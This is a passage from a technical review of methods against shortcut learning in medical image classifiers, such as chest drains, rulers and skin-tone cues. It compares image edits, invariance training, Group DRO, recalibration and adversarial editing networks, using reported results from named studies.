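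An edit that uses the diagnosis can add diagnostic information to an image. When Jin and colleagues repainted skin images, their text prompt named the diagnosis, so the generator could encode it in the training images. A clinic cannot make the same edit for a new patient, whose diagnosis is not yet known.

How much diagnostic information survives removal of the cue depends on the population. In the 1,000 training images, the sign and the cue together provide 0.80 bits of information about the diagnosis (1 bit would fully determine it), and the sign alone provides 0.39. Removing the cue completely therefore loses about half of the information at the training hospital. In a population where the cue is unrelated to the disease, removing it loses no diagnostic information.

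Taken alone, the inequality suggests giving a good classifier the unedited image. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, show why an edit can still help. They study two classes of points in $d$ dimensions, normally distributed around two centres. The classifier estimates each centre from $N$ training examples and assigns a new point to the nearer one. Its error rate is approximately

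$$Q\!\left(\frac{\sqrt S}{\sqrt{1+\frac1N\left(1+\frac{d}{2S}\right)+\frac{d}{4SN^2}}}\right),$$

where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$, and $\sqrt S$ is half the distance between the centres divided by the standard deviation. Their edit reduces the number of dimensions from $d$ to $k$ while keeping the full distance between the centres. It replaces $d$ with $k$ in the formula and leaves $S$ alone, so it lowers the error for every finite $N$.

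Suppose the class centres are three standard deviations apart and the edit cuts 2,000 dimensions to 1,000. With 500 training examples per class, the error rate falls from 13.8% to 10.6%. With 50,000 per class, it falls only from 6.77% to 6.72%, close to the 6.68% error rate of the best possible classifier. The edit removes noise that the classifier would otherwise need more examples to average out, but it adds no information. In experiments on noisy everyday photographs, removing the noise before training also helped, and the relative gain was largest for training sets of intermediate size.

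Cropping X-rays to the lungs could help a classifier with little training data in the same way, even if the margins contained no cue. But the proof assumes that the edit keeps all the information that separates the classes, and a tight lung mask may remove some of it. The theory also assumes that training and test data come from the same population, so the gain it predicts doesn't come from removing a shortcut. If the correlation between the cue and the diagnosis changes between hospitals, deleting the cue can help however large the training set is.

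### Signs that remain in the representation

A trained network can also encode signs of disease without using them in its predictions. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on synthetic images that combined a real feature with a spurious one. Even when a network misclassified every image in its worst group, a simple classifier could still recover the real feature from the network's representation.

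*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) extended this to six datasets. One contained photographs of birds in which the background usually matched the type of bird. Accuracy in the worst group was 68.8% with standard training and 90.6% with Group DRO. With the heads refitted on balanced data, the standard network reached 91.1% and the Group DRO network 90.0%. Group DRO had mostly improved how the features were weighted, and its encoder was no better than the standard one.

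Refitting the head rarely helped on the chest X-rays used by Izmailov and colleagues, where the task was detecting pneumothorax and the spurious cue was a chest drain. They take this as a sign that the original head already weighted the features well. The cause seems at least as likely to be the data, which included no healthy patients labelled as having a drain. A drain therefore still always meant disease in the images used for refitting, and nothing in them would train the new head to ignore it.

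There are also theoretical reasons to expect less from a medical encoder. *Freeze then Train* (2022) shows, for a simplified model of the data, that standard training is guaranteed to preserve useful real features only if they are less noisy than the spurious ones. A faint pneumothorax beside a bright drain does not meet this condition. *Complexity Matters* (2024) finds that an easy spurious feature slows the learning of the real one. If training stops early, the encoder may therefore have learned the signs of disease poorly, and training a new head cannot recover features the encoder did not learn.

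### Recalibrating patients with and without a drain

Kina and Petersen tested whether the signs survive in classifiers that have clearly learned to rely on drains. Their main training set had 2,307 CheXpert images, with drains in 75% of the patients with pneumothorax and 25% of those without it. If these two groups were the same size, 75% of patients with a drain and 25% of those without one would have pneumothorax.

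They treat the shortcut as a problem of calibration. Standard training tends to match the average score in each group to the prevalence in that group, so it pushes scores up when there is a drain and down when there is none. To undo this, they adjust both groups to one common prevalence $\pi^*$. In terms of odds, a score $r$ from a group with prevalence $\pi_g$ becomes a new score $r'$ given by

$$\frac{r'}{1-r'}=\frac{r}{1-r}\cdot\frac{1-\pi_g}{\pi_g}\cdot\frac{\pi^*}{1-\pi^*}.$$

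Setting $\pi^*=0.5$ makes the last factor 1. For a patient with a drain and a score of 0.75, the odds of 3 are divided by the group's odds, also 3, which gives new odds of 1 and a score of 0.50. For a patient without a drain and with a score of 0.25, both odds are 1/3, so the new score is also 0.50. A classifier that used only the presence or absence of a drain would give these original scores of 0.75 and 0.25, so after the adjustment, that information alone no longer changes the predicted probability of disease. A score of 0.90 with a drain and a score of 0.50 without one both become 0.75.

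Kina and Petersen fitted a separate calibration curve for each group on the validation images, without retraining the network. They weighted the images so that diseased and healthy patients counted equally. They also tested two foundation models with frozen encoders (MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight) and a second X-ray dataset, SIIM-ACR. The table gives AUROCs on aligned and misaligned images.

| Network | Aligned, before | Misaligned, before | Aligned, after | Misaligned, after |
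|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CheXpert | 0.995 | 0.226 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP, CheXpert | 0.893 | 0.568 | 0.757 | 0.874 |
| MedImageInsight, CheXpert | 0.898 | 0.642 | 0.730 | 0.893 |
| DenseNet-121, SIIM-ACR | 0.991 | 0.496 | 0.893 | 0.731 |

A classifier that relied only on the drain would score 0.5 on both sets after recalibration. The 0.73 in the first row therefore means that the scores also ranked patients by disease, although the drain had a stronger effect on them. Most of the drop from 0.995 occurred because that figure was inflated, since aligned images can't show whether the classifier works without the drain.

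Kina and Petersen conclude that the head is the main bottleneck and that the representation still contains diagnostic features. Their result supports the claim about the representation more firmly than the claim about the head. They report no comparison with a network trained on images in which drains and pneumothorax were unrelated, so it is unknown how much the shortcut reduced diagnostic performance. With both foundation models, the misaligned score was higher than the aligned one after the correction. Among patients with the same diagnosis, those with a drain now tended to score lower, so the correction seems to have gone too far.

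The test set had only 100 images, 25 for each combination of drain and disease. An AUROC of 0.73 from 25 diseased and 25 healthy patients has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.59 to 0.87. The rise from 0.226 is too large to be due to chance, but the differences between remedies are less certain. The researchers also discarded CheXpert images that their automatic detector could not confidently classify as having a drain or not, which probably removed many of the drains that are hardest to see.

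Recalibration also has a practical drawback, because the clinic must know whether each new patient has a drain. The drain detector had an AUROC of 0.84 on a test set of 60 images. If a detector misses a drain, the formula raises a score of 0.75 to 0.90 instead of lowering it to 0.50.

An alternative from the same paper avoids this requirement. During training, it penalizes the difference in average score between patients with and without a drain, computed separately for diseased and healthy patients. With MedImageInsight, it reached 0.773 on aligned images and 0.890 on misaligned ones, slightly better than recalibration.

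### Adjusting to the next hospital

Using one prevalence for both groups is a cautious choice. If the developer knows how the cue and the disease are related at the next hospital, the cue can improve the diagnosis there. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, estimate this relation from the new hospital's images, without needing diagnoses for them. Their classifier predicts the disease $y$ and the cue $a$ together, and they adjust its output with

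$$p_{\text{new}}(y,a\mid x)\;\propto\;p_{\text{train}}(y,a\mid x)\,\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y,a)}{p_{\text{train}}(y,a)}.$$

The new frequencies $p_{\text{new}}(y,a)$ are estimated iteratively. Each round adjusts the predictions using the current estimate, then averages the adjusted predictions to get the next estimate, until the estimates converge.

One study trained classifiers for pleural effusion on CheXpert images in which sex was strongly correlated with the disease, then tested them on 21 sets with different correlations. Classifiers with standard training did steadily worse as the correlation moved away from its training value. Those trained to be invariant scored about the same on every test set, and generally better than the standard ones once the correlation had shifted. The adjusted classifiers did better still, except where sex and effusion were unrelated, so that sex could not help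 predict the disease.

The method assumes that images of patients with the same sex and diagnosis look the same at both hospitals, so it could fail if the scanner changes. It is also better suited to handling patient sex than chest drains as a cue. A drain may predict pneumothorax very well at the next hospital, but only because a doctor has already diagnosed it.

### Patterns that people cannot interpret

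Dealing with cues one at a time requires a list of them. A developer could try to discourage every pattern too faint for a radiologist to recognise, but Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, found that such patterns contribute a good deal to accuracy. They used five sets of small medical images, each 32 by 32 pixels, and isolated the faint patterns as follows:

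1. Train an ordinary network.
2. For each training image it classifies correctly, pick a class at random and change the pixels until the network chooses that class. No pixel may change by more than 4 levels on a 255-level scale.
3. Label the altered image with the random class.
4. Train a second network on these images alone, and test it on the original images with their true labels.

The altered images look unchanged and mislabelled to a specialist. Only the faint patterns match the new labels, so the second network can beat chance only by learning those patterns. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its per-class accuracies, was 59.24% on tissue slides, where chance is 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where chance is 50%.

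The researchers then trained networks to give the same answer before and after such tiny changes, which makes the networks less likely to use faint patterns. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent. The corrupted images had added noise, blur, compression or changes in contrast.

| Images | Training | Original images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Ordinary | 88.55 | 24.89 |
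| Tissue slides | Faint patterns discouraged | 76.08 | 45.78 |
| Retinal scans | Ordinary | 82.90 | 27.72 |
| Retinal scans | Faint patterns discouraged | 72.60 | 60.90 |

Across the five datasets, discouraging faint patterns lowered performance on the original images by 2 to 12 percentage points. It raised performance on corrupted images by 8 to 33 points for most datasets, but the pneumonia X-rays were an exception.

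It is unclear whether the lost accuracy points came from spurious cues or real diagnostic ability. A faint pattern could be fine tissue texture that changes with disease, or it could be a scanner's noise. Either would raise accuracy on images from the same archive, so telling them apart would require testing on images from other hospitals. Mouton and colleagues tested only artificial corruptions. They also did not train the ordinary networks on corrupted images, which might have narrowed the gap with a smaller loss of accuracy.

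### When the cue describes the patient

Deleting a colour chart removes no information about the patient, but removing age or sex cues can remove diagnostic information, because age and sex can be related to the disease. Breast cancer, for example, is much more common in women than in men. Marginal invariance forces errors whenever prevalence differs between groups, and the error rate is at least 25% in the example of 200 patients.

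Even when a disease is equally common in both groups, invariance can discard relevant information. Besides differences in severity, Petersen and colleagues point out that men and women may have different proportions of disease subtypes, and that some images are harder to read. If breast tissue obscures part of an X-ray, the classifier should be less confident, but invariance requires the same distribution of confidence scores in both groups.

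Counterfactual invariance has the same difficulty, because someone has to decide whether torso shape, organ size and the disease's appearance should also change when imagining the same patient with the other sex. Petersen and colleagues add that encoding sex or ethnicity may even be useful. A network trained only to predict the disease could learn the few physical differences that matter for it, on a continuous scale, without sorting patients into social categories.

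They object to strict invariance. They accept that a mild penalty against encoding a characteristic more strongly than necessary may help, and that invariance can be useful when a new hospital supplies images without diagnoses.

In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) prove a limit on when invariance can remove group information without losing diagnostic information. They call the removal effective if standard training would have encoded the group information, and harmless if the representation still contains everything in the test images that helps to predict the label. Their proof assumes that standard training encodes a feature only if it helps to predict the label. Effective removal therefore always deletes something useful for the training population, so it cannot be harmless on test images from that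 population. It can be harmless only if the test population differs.

One study compared adversarial training with standard training on chest X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs, using 11 combinations of dataset and patient characteristic. When training and test images came from the same population, adversarial training left accuracy about the same or lowered it for both patient groups. The study then introduced a bias into one group's training images and tested on unbiased ones. Adversarial training helped when the bias came from corrupting that group's images and the group was easy to recognise, but it helped little when the bias came from removing patients or changing labels.

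How easily a network can recognise a patient's group, such as sex, varies widely. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) report that networks predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.98 or more from chest X-rays and 0.64 from retinal photographs. Where group membership was hard to recognise, adversarial training substantially lowered accuracy for both groups. Jones and colleagues suggest that group and disease features are more entangled in such images.

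The case for invariance is therefore strongest for cues such as a scanner's signature, which is easy to recognise, alters the image and may be absent at the next hospital. There is also some support for invariance to patient characteristics, since Yang and colleagues found that networks encoding less demographic information had smaller fairness gaps at outside hospitals. But the training data alone cannot justify the choice because, as Jones and Glocker point out, the same dataset can fit opposing explanations of why two groups differ. A higher disease prevalence in one group may reflect biology or unequal access to care, and someone who knows the patients has to judge which.

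### Suppressing a cue only where it appears

Suppressing an artefact can also harm the classification of images that never contained it. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) measured this harm on ISIC 2019, using classifiers that were already trained. The artefacts were plasters, pen marks on the skin and light reflections.

The existing method that they improved on finds a direction $v$, of length 1, along which the representation changes when the artefact is present. It then replaces each image's position along that direction with the average for images without the artefact:

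$$z'=z-v\,v^{\top}(z-\bar z),$$

where $z$ is the image's representation and $\bar z$ is that average. This is harmless only if the direction encodes nothing but the artefact. In the skin classifier, the direction for reflections also responded to pale skin and white patches.

Reactive correction applies the same formula only when a detector finds the artefact or, in another version, when the classifier's first prediction is a diagnosis that accompanied the artefact in training. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three kinds of network, on images without artefacts ("clean") and on test images to which the researchers had added a reflection.

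| Correction | ResNet18, clean | ResNet18, reflection | VGG16, clean | VGG16, reflection | EfficientNet-B0, clean | EfficientNet-B0, reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 50.1 | 79.5 | 20.1 | 85.3 | 57.9 |
| Every image | 61.0 | 45.1 | 63.8 | 56.8 | 51.5 | 51.7 |
| If the detector finds an artefact | 83.0 | 46.2 | 79.2 | 27.6 | 83.5 | 59.8 |
| If the first answer is a linked diagnosis | 83.3 | 59.5 | 78.2 | 47.7 | 78.6 | 65.7 |

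The clean images contain none of the artefacts, so an inflated starting score can explain little of ResNet18's fall in accuracy from 83.3% to 61.0%, and most of the fall must be real damage. Accuracy understates that damage, because the F1 score fell from 79.4% to 21.5%. The corrected network was probably giving most lesions the most common diagnosis.

Both reactive versions prevented most of this harm but removed the shortcut less consistently. With VGG16, correcting every image worked best when every image had a reflection, and the detector version recovered only a small part of the loss. With ResNet18, the detector version did slightly worse on reflections than no correction. Correcting only after a linked diagnosis beat no correction with all three networks, and it needs no detector.

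If the detector misses the artefact, the shortcut stays in place. Even with a perfect detector, the correction would still remove signs of disease that lie along the same direction as the artefact in images that contain it.

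## The two approaches compared on the same images, and combined

Few studies compare image editing with a training-time method on the same images, and those on X-rays and stained slides found neither approach consistently better. ISNet beat lung segmentation on X-rays, while the ranking of stain normalisation and adversarial training on slides varied by task. Skin images suit the comparison well because rulers, ink and colour charts often lie beside the lesion, where an edit can erase them, and are visible enough for people to label for training.

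### Erasing the background or unlearning seven artefacts

In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020), Bissoto, Valle and Avila labelled seven artefacts by hand in 2,594 ISIC images and 872 images from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection with many difficult cases. The artefacts were dark corners, hair, rulers, ink, patches stuck to the skin, and the borders and bubbles of the gel used in dermoscopy (photography through a skin magnifier). None correlated more than modestly with malignancy. The team suggests that a network may combine several weak correlations or, more probably, use differences in equipment that people can't see.

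Their image edit left the lesion untouched and replaced every other pixel with the pixel at the same position in the average training image. They edited training and test images the same way. They chose the average image over a solid colour to disturb the network less.

Their training remedy was gradient reversal with seven extra heads, one per artefact. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei later suspected that these heads interfered with one another. The network first learned to diagnose for 100 passes through the data, then trained for another 100 with all the heads attached. During this second stage, the artefact heads' gradients were reversed and multiplied by 0.3 before they reached the encoder.

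To test both remedies, the team split the ISIC images into what they call trap sets, where the artefacts' correlations with malignancy are stronger than usual in the training set and reversed in the test set. They also tested on the Atlas, which has dermoscopic images and ordinary photographs. The table gives AUROCs averaged over five splits.

| Network | Remedy | Reversed test | Atlas, dermoscopic | Atlas, ordinary photographs |
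|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | None | 0.447 | 0.722 | 0.658 |
| ResNet18 | Background erased | 0.624 | 0.705 | not reported |
| ResNet18 | Unlearning | 0.514 | 0.760 | 0.682 |
| Inceptionv4 | None | 0.526 | 0.785 | 0.634 |
| Inceptionv4 | Background erased | 0.558 | 0.724 | not reported |
| ResNet152 | Unlearning | 0.545 | 0.784 | 0.701 |

Only the ResNet18 rows allow a fair comparison of the two approaches. ResNet152 has no untreated baseline, so the rise from 0.634 to 0.701 on ordinary photographs may come from the change of network. With ResNet18 the rise was 0.024, no larger than the variation between splits.

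Neither remedy did better on both kinds of test. On the reversed test, any remaining reliance on artefacts lowers the score, so the remedy that deletes most of them has an advantage even if it also deletes useful skin. In the Atlas, the artefacts were not selected to point to the wrong answer, and there are no gel borders or patches. Erasing the background therefore helps less there, and the network loses any diagnostic information in the surrounding skin. Unlearning keeps that skin, but it left the network at chance on the reversed test.

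Unlearning's gain of 0.038 on the dermoscopic Atlas images is larger than the variation between splits. Some of the gain could come from the longer training, because Bissoto and colleagues report no control trained for the extra 100 passes without reversed gradients.

### What erasing cost on ordinary data

Without the artificial bias, replacing the background lowered Inceptionv4's AUROC on ISIC images from 0.863 to 0.815. Because the training and test images came from the same archive, that drop alone could reflect the loss of spurious cues that had inflated the score. But on the Atlas, where cues specific to ISIC should help less, the AUROC fell further, from 0.835 to 0.771. This points to a real loss of diagnostic information, although the Atlas masks came from a segmentation network and may have removed parts of some lesions.

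The edit also left the lesion's size and position visible. When the team covered each lesion with a black box and replaced the background as well, leaving little visible except the box, the AUROC was still 0.670. Size is a legitimate sign of melanoma, but these photographs have no common scale, so a lesion's apparent size also depends on how the photograph was taken.

### Pixels or features?

Bissoto and colleagues conclude that bias "needs to be dealt with in the feature space", meaning in the network's representation. They argue that hair, gel bubbles and even rulers often lie on top of the lesion, where replacing the background can't remove them. This may well be why erasing reached only 0.624 on the reversed test.

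Their figures only partly support the conclusion. Against the planted correlation, the method that operated on features scored lower than the one that operated on pixels (0.514 versus 0.624). The argument also applies to only one particular edit, since inpainting can remove a hair that crosses a lesion. The Atlas and Inceptionv4 results support their view better. With Inceptionv4, erasing raised the score by only 0.032 on the reversed test and lowered it by 0.061 on the dermoscopic Atlas images.

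Their version of unlearning may have been too weak. The encoder was only the first half of the ResNet, and each artefact head was a single linear layer, while the diagnosis head contained the whole second half. The encoder's output could have retained information about a ruler that the linear heads couldn't detect but the far more flexible diagnosis head could still use. That can't be the full explanation, because deeper artefact heads didn't help, and neither did moving the point where the encoder ends or training on about ten times as many images with automatic artefact labels.

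### Removing the background only at test time

Two years later, the group's *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (Bissoto, Barata and colleagues, 2022) combined a training remedy with an image edit. The researchers trained with Group DRO, treating each combination of the seven artefacts and the diagnosis as a separate group. Just over 90 of the 256 possible groups contained any training images. The artefact labels for the larger ISIC 2019 collection came from classifiers trained on the earlier hand labels.

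The edit, called NoiseCrop, applies only to test images:

1. Outline the lesion, and expand the outline until it has no inward curves.
2. Replace everything outside it with random coloured noise.
3. Crop and enlarge the image so that the lesion fills as much of it as possible.

The last step removes the size cue that the 2020 edit had left in place. The network never trains on such images.

The researchers built new trap sets with adjustable bias. Even at the strongest setting, the correlations were moderate. For rulers, the correlation with melanoma was 0.35 in training and −0.34 in the test set, and for dark corners it was 0.36 and −0.44. The table gives AUROCs at that setting.

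| Training | Original test images | Test images after NoiseCrop |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.58 | above 0.72 |
| Group DRO | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Editing the test images raised the ordinary classifier's score by about 0.14 without retraining. On the edited images, Group DRO added at most 0.02. Bissoto and colleagues write that both steps are necessary for more robust models, but on this test nearly all of the improvement came from the edit.

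The ordinary classifier must have learned real signs of melanoma, since it could use them as soon as the artefacts were removed. This agrees with Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that classifiers learn useful features even when their training data is biased. Sourget and colleagues' X-ray classifiers did poorly when they were similarly switched to images showing only the lungs, perhaps because those images were more unfamiliar to them or because the classifiers had learned less about the lungs.

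Group DRO was tuned on a validation set with the same bias as the training set, as is realistic. When it was tuned using the test distribution instead, the AUROC reached 0.77, so better tuning data would have improved performance more than combining the two remedies did.

### Unfamiliar artefacts

The combination did much worse on data from elsewhere. The four outside test sets were PH2 (200 dermoscopic images), PAD-UFES-20 (531 smartphone photographs), and the dermoscopic images and ordinary photographs of Derm7pt, a version of the Atlas. Group DRO with NoiseCrop consistently beat standard training only on PAD-UFES-20. Group DRO alone was better on PH2 at every strength of bias, and on Derm7pt's ordinary photographs when the training bias was strong. Standard training remained ahead on Derm7pt's dermoscopic images.

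Bissoto and colleagues compared the artefacts in each set to explain this pattern. PH2 has dark corners and PAD-UFES-20 has ink, both similar to those in the training images, whereas Derm7pt has few dark corners and a different style of ruler. They infer that the networks had learned to ignore particular artefacts rather than to prefer signs of disease in general. The explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the results, and four datasets that differ in many other ways can't confirm it. A direct test would leave one artefact out of the training images and add it to the test images.

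It is also unclear why NoiseCrop usually hurt performance on outside data. The researchers doubt that the noise was the cause, because NoiseCrop had worked so well on the trap sets. That argument is weak because deleting the reversed artefacts in a trap set brings a large gain that could easily hide a loss from the noise, and there is less to gain on outside data. The researchers think it more likely that standard training scores well on outside images partly by using other weak cues in the background. If so, part of its lead there does not reflect better diagnosis.

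### Muting features with a few clicks

NoiseCrop needs an outline of every new lesion and discards the healthy skin around it. Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Selection for Robust Skin Lesion Analysis*, moved the test-time correction from the pixels to the representation. Someone marks a few points on the lesion and the same number on the background or on artefacts. The encoder's last layer produces a map of each feature's strength across the image, and with $z_c(k)$ for the strength of feature $c$ at point $k$, each feature gets the score

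$$S_c=\alpha\sum_{k\in\text{lesion}}z_c(k)-(1-\alpha)\sum_{k\in\text{artefact}}z_c(k).$$

The method keeps the 10% of features with the highest scores and sets the rest to zero before the head makes its prediction. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.4, with one point on the lesion and one on a ruler. A feature with strength 3 on the lesion and 1 on the ruler scores 0.6. Another with strength 3 on the lesion and 4 on the ruler scores −1.2 and would probably be set to zero. The method selects features separately for each image and never changes the network's weights.

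On the strongest trap set, the AUROC was 0.584 with no correction and 0.727 with NoiseCrop. Muting features gave 0.682 with one point on the lesion and one on the background, 0.722 when the second point was on an artefact instead, and 0.750 with 20 points of each kind. That last result is 0.023 above NoiseCrop's, which is less than NoiseCrop's variation between runs (0.031), though muting features also scored higher than NoiseCrop at weaker levels of bias.

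This result supports working on features more strongly than anything in the 2020 study, since the method matched an image edit while leaving the surrounding skin available. But the method needs a person to mark every new image, and the team didn't place points on hair or gel because a few points can't describe them. They also tested only on trap sets, so nobody knows whether it avoids NoiseCrop's losses on outside data.

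### New backgrounds against gradient reversal

The most recent direct comparison, Attia and Mukherjee's *CAMEO* (2026), changes the background in the training images and treats the tone of the skin around a lesion as the cue. Attia and Mukherjee take a rough outline of the lesion from an earlier classifier's heatmaps and repaint everything outside it with textured synthetic skin in one of six tones. The final classifier trains on both the originals and the repainted copies. The edits are finished before the final classifier starts training, so this is non-adaptive preprocessing even though the outlines come from a classifier.

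The comparison method was gradient reversal against the brightness of the image border, trained on the same 774 melanomas and 774 other lesions. The test set had 342 images, each with its original background and with a synthetic one. The table gives accuracy, averaged over five runs in the first row and from single runs in the others.

| Training | Original backgrounds | Swapped backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
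| Original images only | 0.827 | 0.745 |
| Synthetic skin tones added | 0.836 | 0.810 |
| Random backgrounds added | 0.830 | 0.816 |
| Gradient reversal | 0.833 | 0.734 |

Changing the backgrounds clearly beat gradient reversal on the swapped images, and realistic skin tones worked no better than random ones. But the test favours changing the backgrounds, because its images were made using the same outlines and the same kind of repainting as the edited training images, while the gradient reversal network was trained without pasted-in backgrounds. Some of that network's errors may come from unfamiliar edges and textures rather than skin tone.

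Results on real patients are much weaker. On 100 ISIC images of darker skin, adding synthetic skin tones to the training images raised accuracy from 0.640 to 0.660, a difference of two images. A network trained on all 6,998 available images, with no remedy and far more benign lesions than melanomas, scored 0.820. Using more real images seems to have helped more than adding synthetic tones, but the comparison is rough because the test set is so small.

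The method's performance depends heavily on how the background is filled. An earlier version filled it with a single flat colour and had an accuracy of 0.787 on original backgrounds but 0.564 on swapped ones. Attia and Mukherjee conclude that the flat fill had become a new shortcut.

Masking or repainting can also leave a classifier much less accurate than it could be. In Jin and colleagues' ruler experiment, accuracy on the second set of images stayed below 0.4 with either method, while a reference classifier trained on a larger collection with artefact labels reached 0.742. The reference classifier scored only 0.628 on images like the original training set, so the untreated classifier's 0.930 there was probably heavily inflated. The study did not include a method that trains for invariance.

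### An editing network that trains against the classifier

All the image edits so far require the developer to decide what to remove. Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Shortcut Removal*, a different group from Müller and Berens, let training decide. They put a small editing network, which they call a lens, in front of the classifier. One part of the lens outputs a map $A$ with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the other outputs replacement pixels $R$. The classifier receives

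$$x'=(1-A)\odot x+A\odot R.$$

This is the inpainting formula with a learned mask. The classifier's weights change to lower the diagnostic loss, while the lens's weights change to raise it, through the same reversal of gradients as in adversarial training. Left unchecked, the lens would erase the disease as well, so it also pays a penalty of

$$\lambda\big(\max(\rho,\bar A)-\rho\big),$$

where $\bar A$ is the average of $A$ over the image. The lens can change a share $\rho$ of the image for free. With $\rho$ at 2.5% and an image of 32 by 32 pixels, that is about 26 pixels. The cheapest way to hurt the classifier is then to erase something small that it relies on heavily, which describes a printed letter much better than a diffuse disease.

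The researchers planted cues in two sets of everyday photographs and tested on images without the cues. The first set had ten classes, and the second had two, geese and pelicans, so guessing would give about 50% on the second. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Photographs and planted cue | Without lens | With lens |
|---|---|---|
| Ten classes, no cue | 75.1 | 76.7 |
| Ten classes, coloured dot | 28.5 | 70.5 |
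| Ten classes, dot in a telling position | 41.9 | 69.0 |
| Geese and pelicans, no cue | 78.9 | 76.1 |
| Geese and pelicans, logo | 51.9 | 74.1 |
| Geese and pelicans, watermark across the image | 52.4 | 61.0 |

The lens recovered most of the loss from dots and logos without any cue labels or masks, but much less from the watermark, which spreads across the picture. The best size limit $\rho$ for the dot was about the share of the image that the dot covered, and much larger values made the classifier worse because the lens erased too much. This makes $\rho$ hard to choose for a developer who doesn't know the cue and therefore doesn't know its size.

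Müller and colleagues' only medical test used chest X-rays of healthy people and patients with COVID-19 or pneumonia. Without the lens, Grad-CAM heatmaps highlighted the corners, mostly where there was text. With the lens, they highlighted more relevant areas, including the lungs. The lens also visibly removed markers and letters. The team did not report accuracy because they had no X-rays known to be free of cues. As the ISNet comparison showed, Grad-CAM maps alone are weak evidence.

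The method could be risky for diagnosis because a small lung nodule or a faint pneumothorax, like a spurious cue, is local and highly predictive, so the lens could learn to erase it. The classifier may also keep its shortcut, because it trains on unedited copies of the images as well, and a clinic would then probably have to run the lens on every new image. The team added the unedited copies because the lens would otherwise stop removing a cue once the classifier had stopped using it. No test showed what happens when a cue points to the wrong class.

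Counterfactual knowledge distillation also uses the classifier to direct the edits, but it doesn't train the classifier and generator against each other. The generator changes each image just enough to reverse the classifier's answer. If the edit changed only a ruler, the edited image goes back into the training set with its original diagnosis. Something other than the classifier has to judge whether the disease changed too. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared this method with Group DRO, last-layer retraining and two methods that suppress a cue's direction in the representation. Counterfactual knowledge distillation improved generalisation most consistently in these tests, which used few images, very strong correlations and validation sets with the same bias.

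The other four methods needed labels for the combinations of cue and class. Delzer and Bender tried each method with true labels and with labels generated automatically by clustering heatmaps, but the clustering worked poorly for complex cues and very rare combinations. The validation sets also contained too few misaligned images to choose settings reliably.

### What each approach requires

The choice often depends on what a developer has available. A hospital that buys a finished classifier may be unable to change its encoder or obtain its training data, but it could still edit new images or use Kina and Petersen's recalibration. Jin and colleagues prefer image edits partly because clinicians can inspect an edited image but not a representation. Boland and colleagues point out that even simple preprocessing needs someone who knows the possible shortcuts and the disease well enough to choose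 a safe crop.

In the table, "ordinary training" means that the developer trains the network in the standard way and needs no other access to its encoder. The last column assumes that the artefact first appears after the classifier is in use.

| Approach | Cue labels | Masks | Access to the encoder | Retraining | Processing in the clinic | When a new artefact appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
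| Masking or replacing the background | None | Organ or lesion, every image | Ordinary training | Yes | Same edit on every image | Disappears if outside the kept region, stays if inside it |
| Inpainting | Which images have the artefact | Artefact, every affected image | Ordinary training | Yes | Same edit, to be safe | Stays until the developer extends the detector |
| Stain or contrast normalisation | None | None | Ordinary training | Yes | Same edit on every image | Usually stays |
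| Adversarial training or dependence penalty | Every training image | None | Changes how it trains | Yes | None | Effect unknown; needs new labels and retraining |
| Resampling or Group DRO | Every training image | None | Ordinary training with new weights | Yes | None | Effect unknown; needs new labels and retraining |
| Attribution penalty | None | Organ or artefact, training images | Changes how it trains | Yes | None | May still change the answer, even outside the organ |
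| Clean teacher | A small set known to lack the cue | None | Changes how it trains | Yes | None | Effect unknown; may need a new clean set |
| Recalibration by cue | Validation images and new patients | None | None | No | Detect the cue, adjust the score | Needs a new detector and new calibration curves |
| NoiseCrop | None | Lesion, every new image | None | No | Outline, add noise, crop | Disappears if outside the lesion |
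| Muting features | None | A few points on every new image | Reads and edits its output | No | A person marks the points | The person can mark it immediately |
| Adversarial editing network | None | None | Sends gradients through it | Yes | Probably the lens on every image | Probably stays, since the lens learned from older images |
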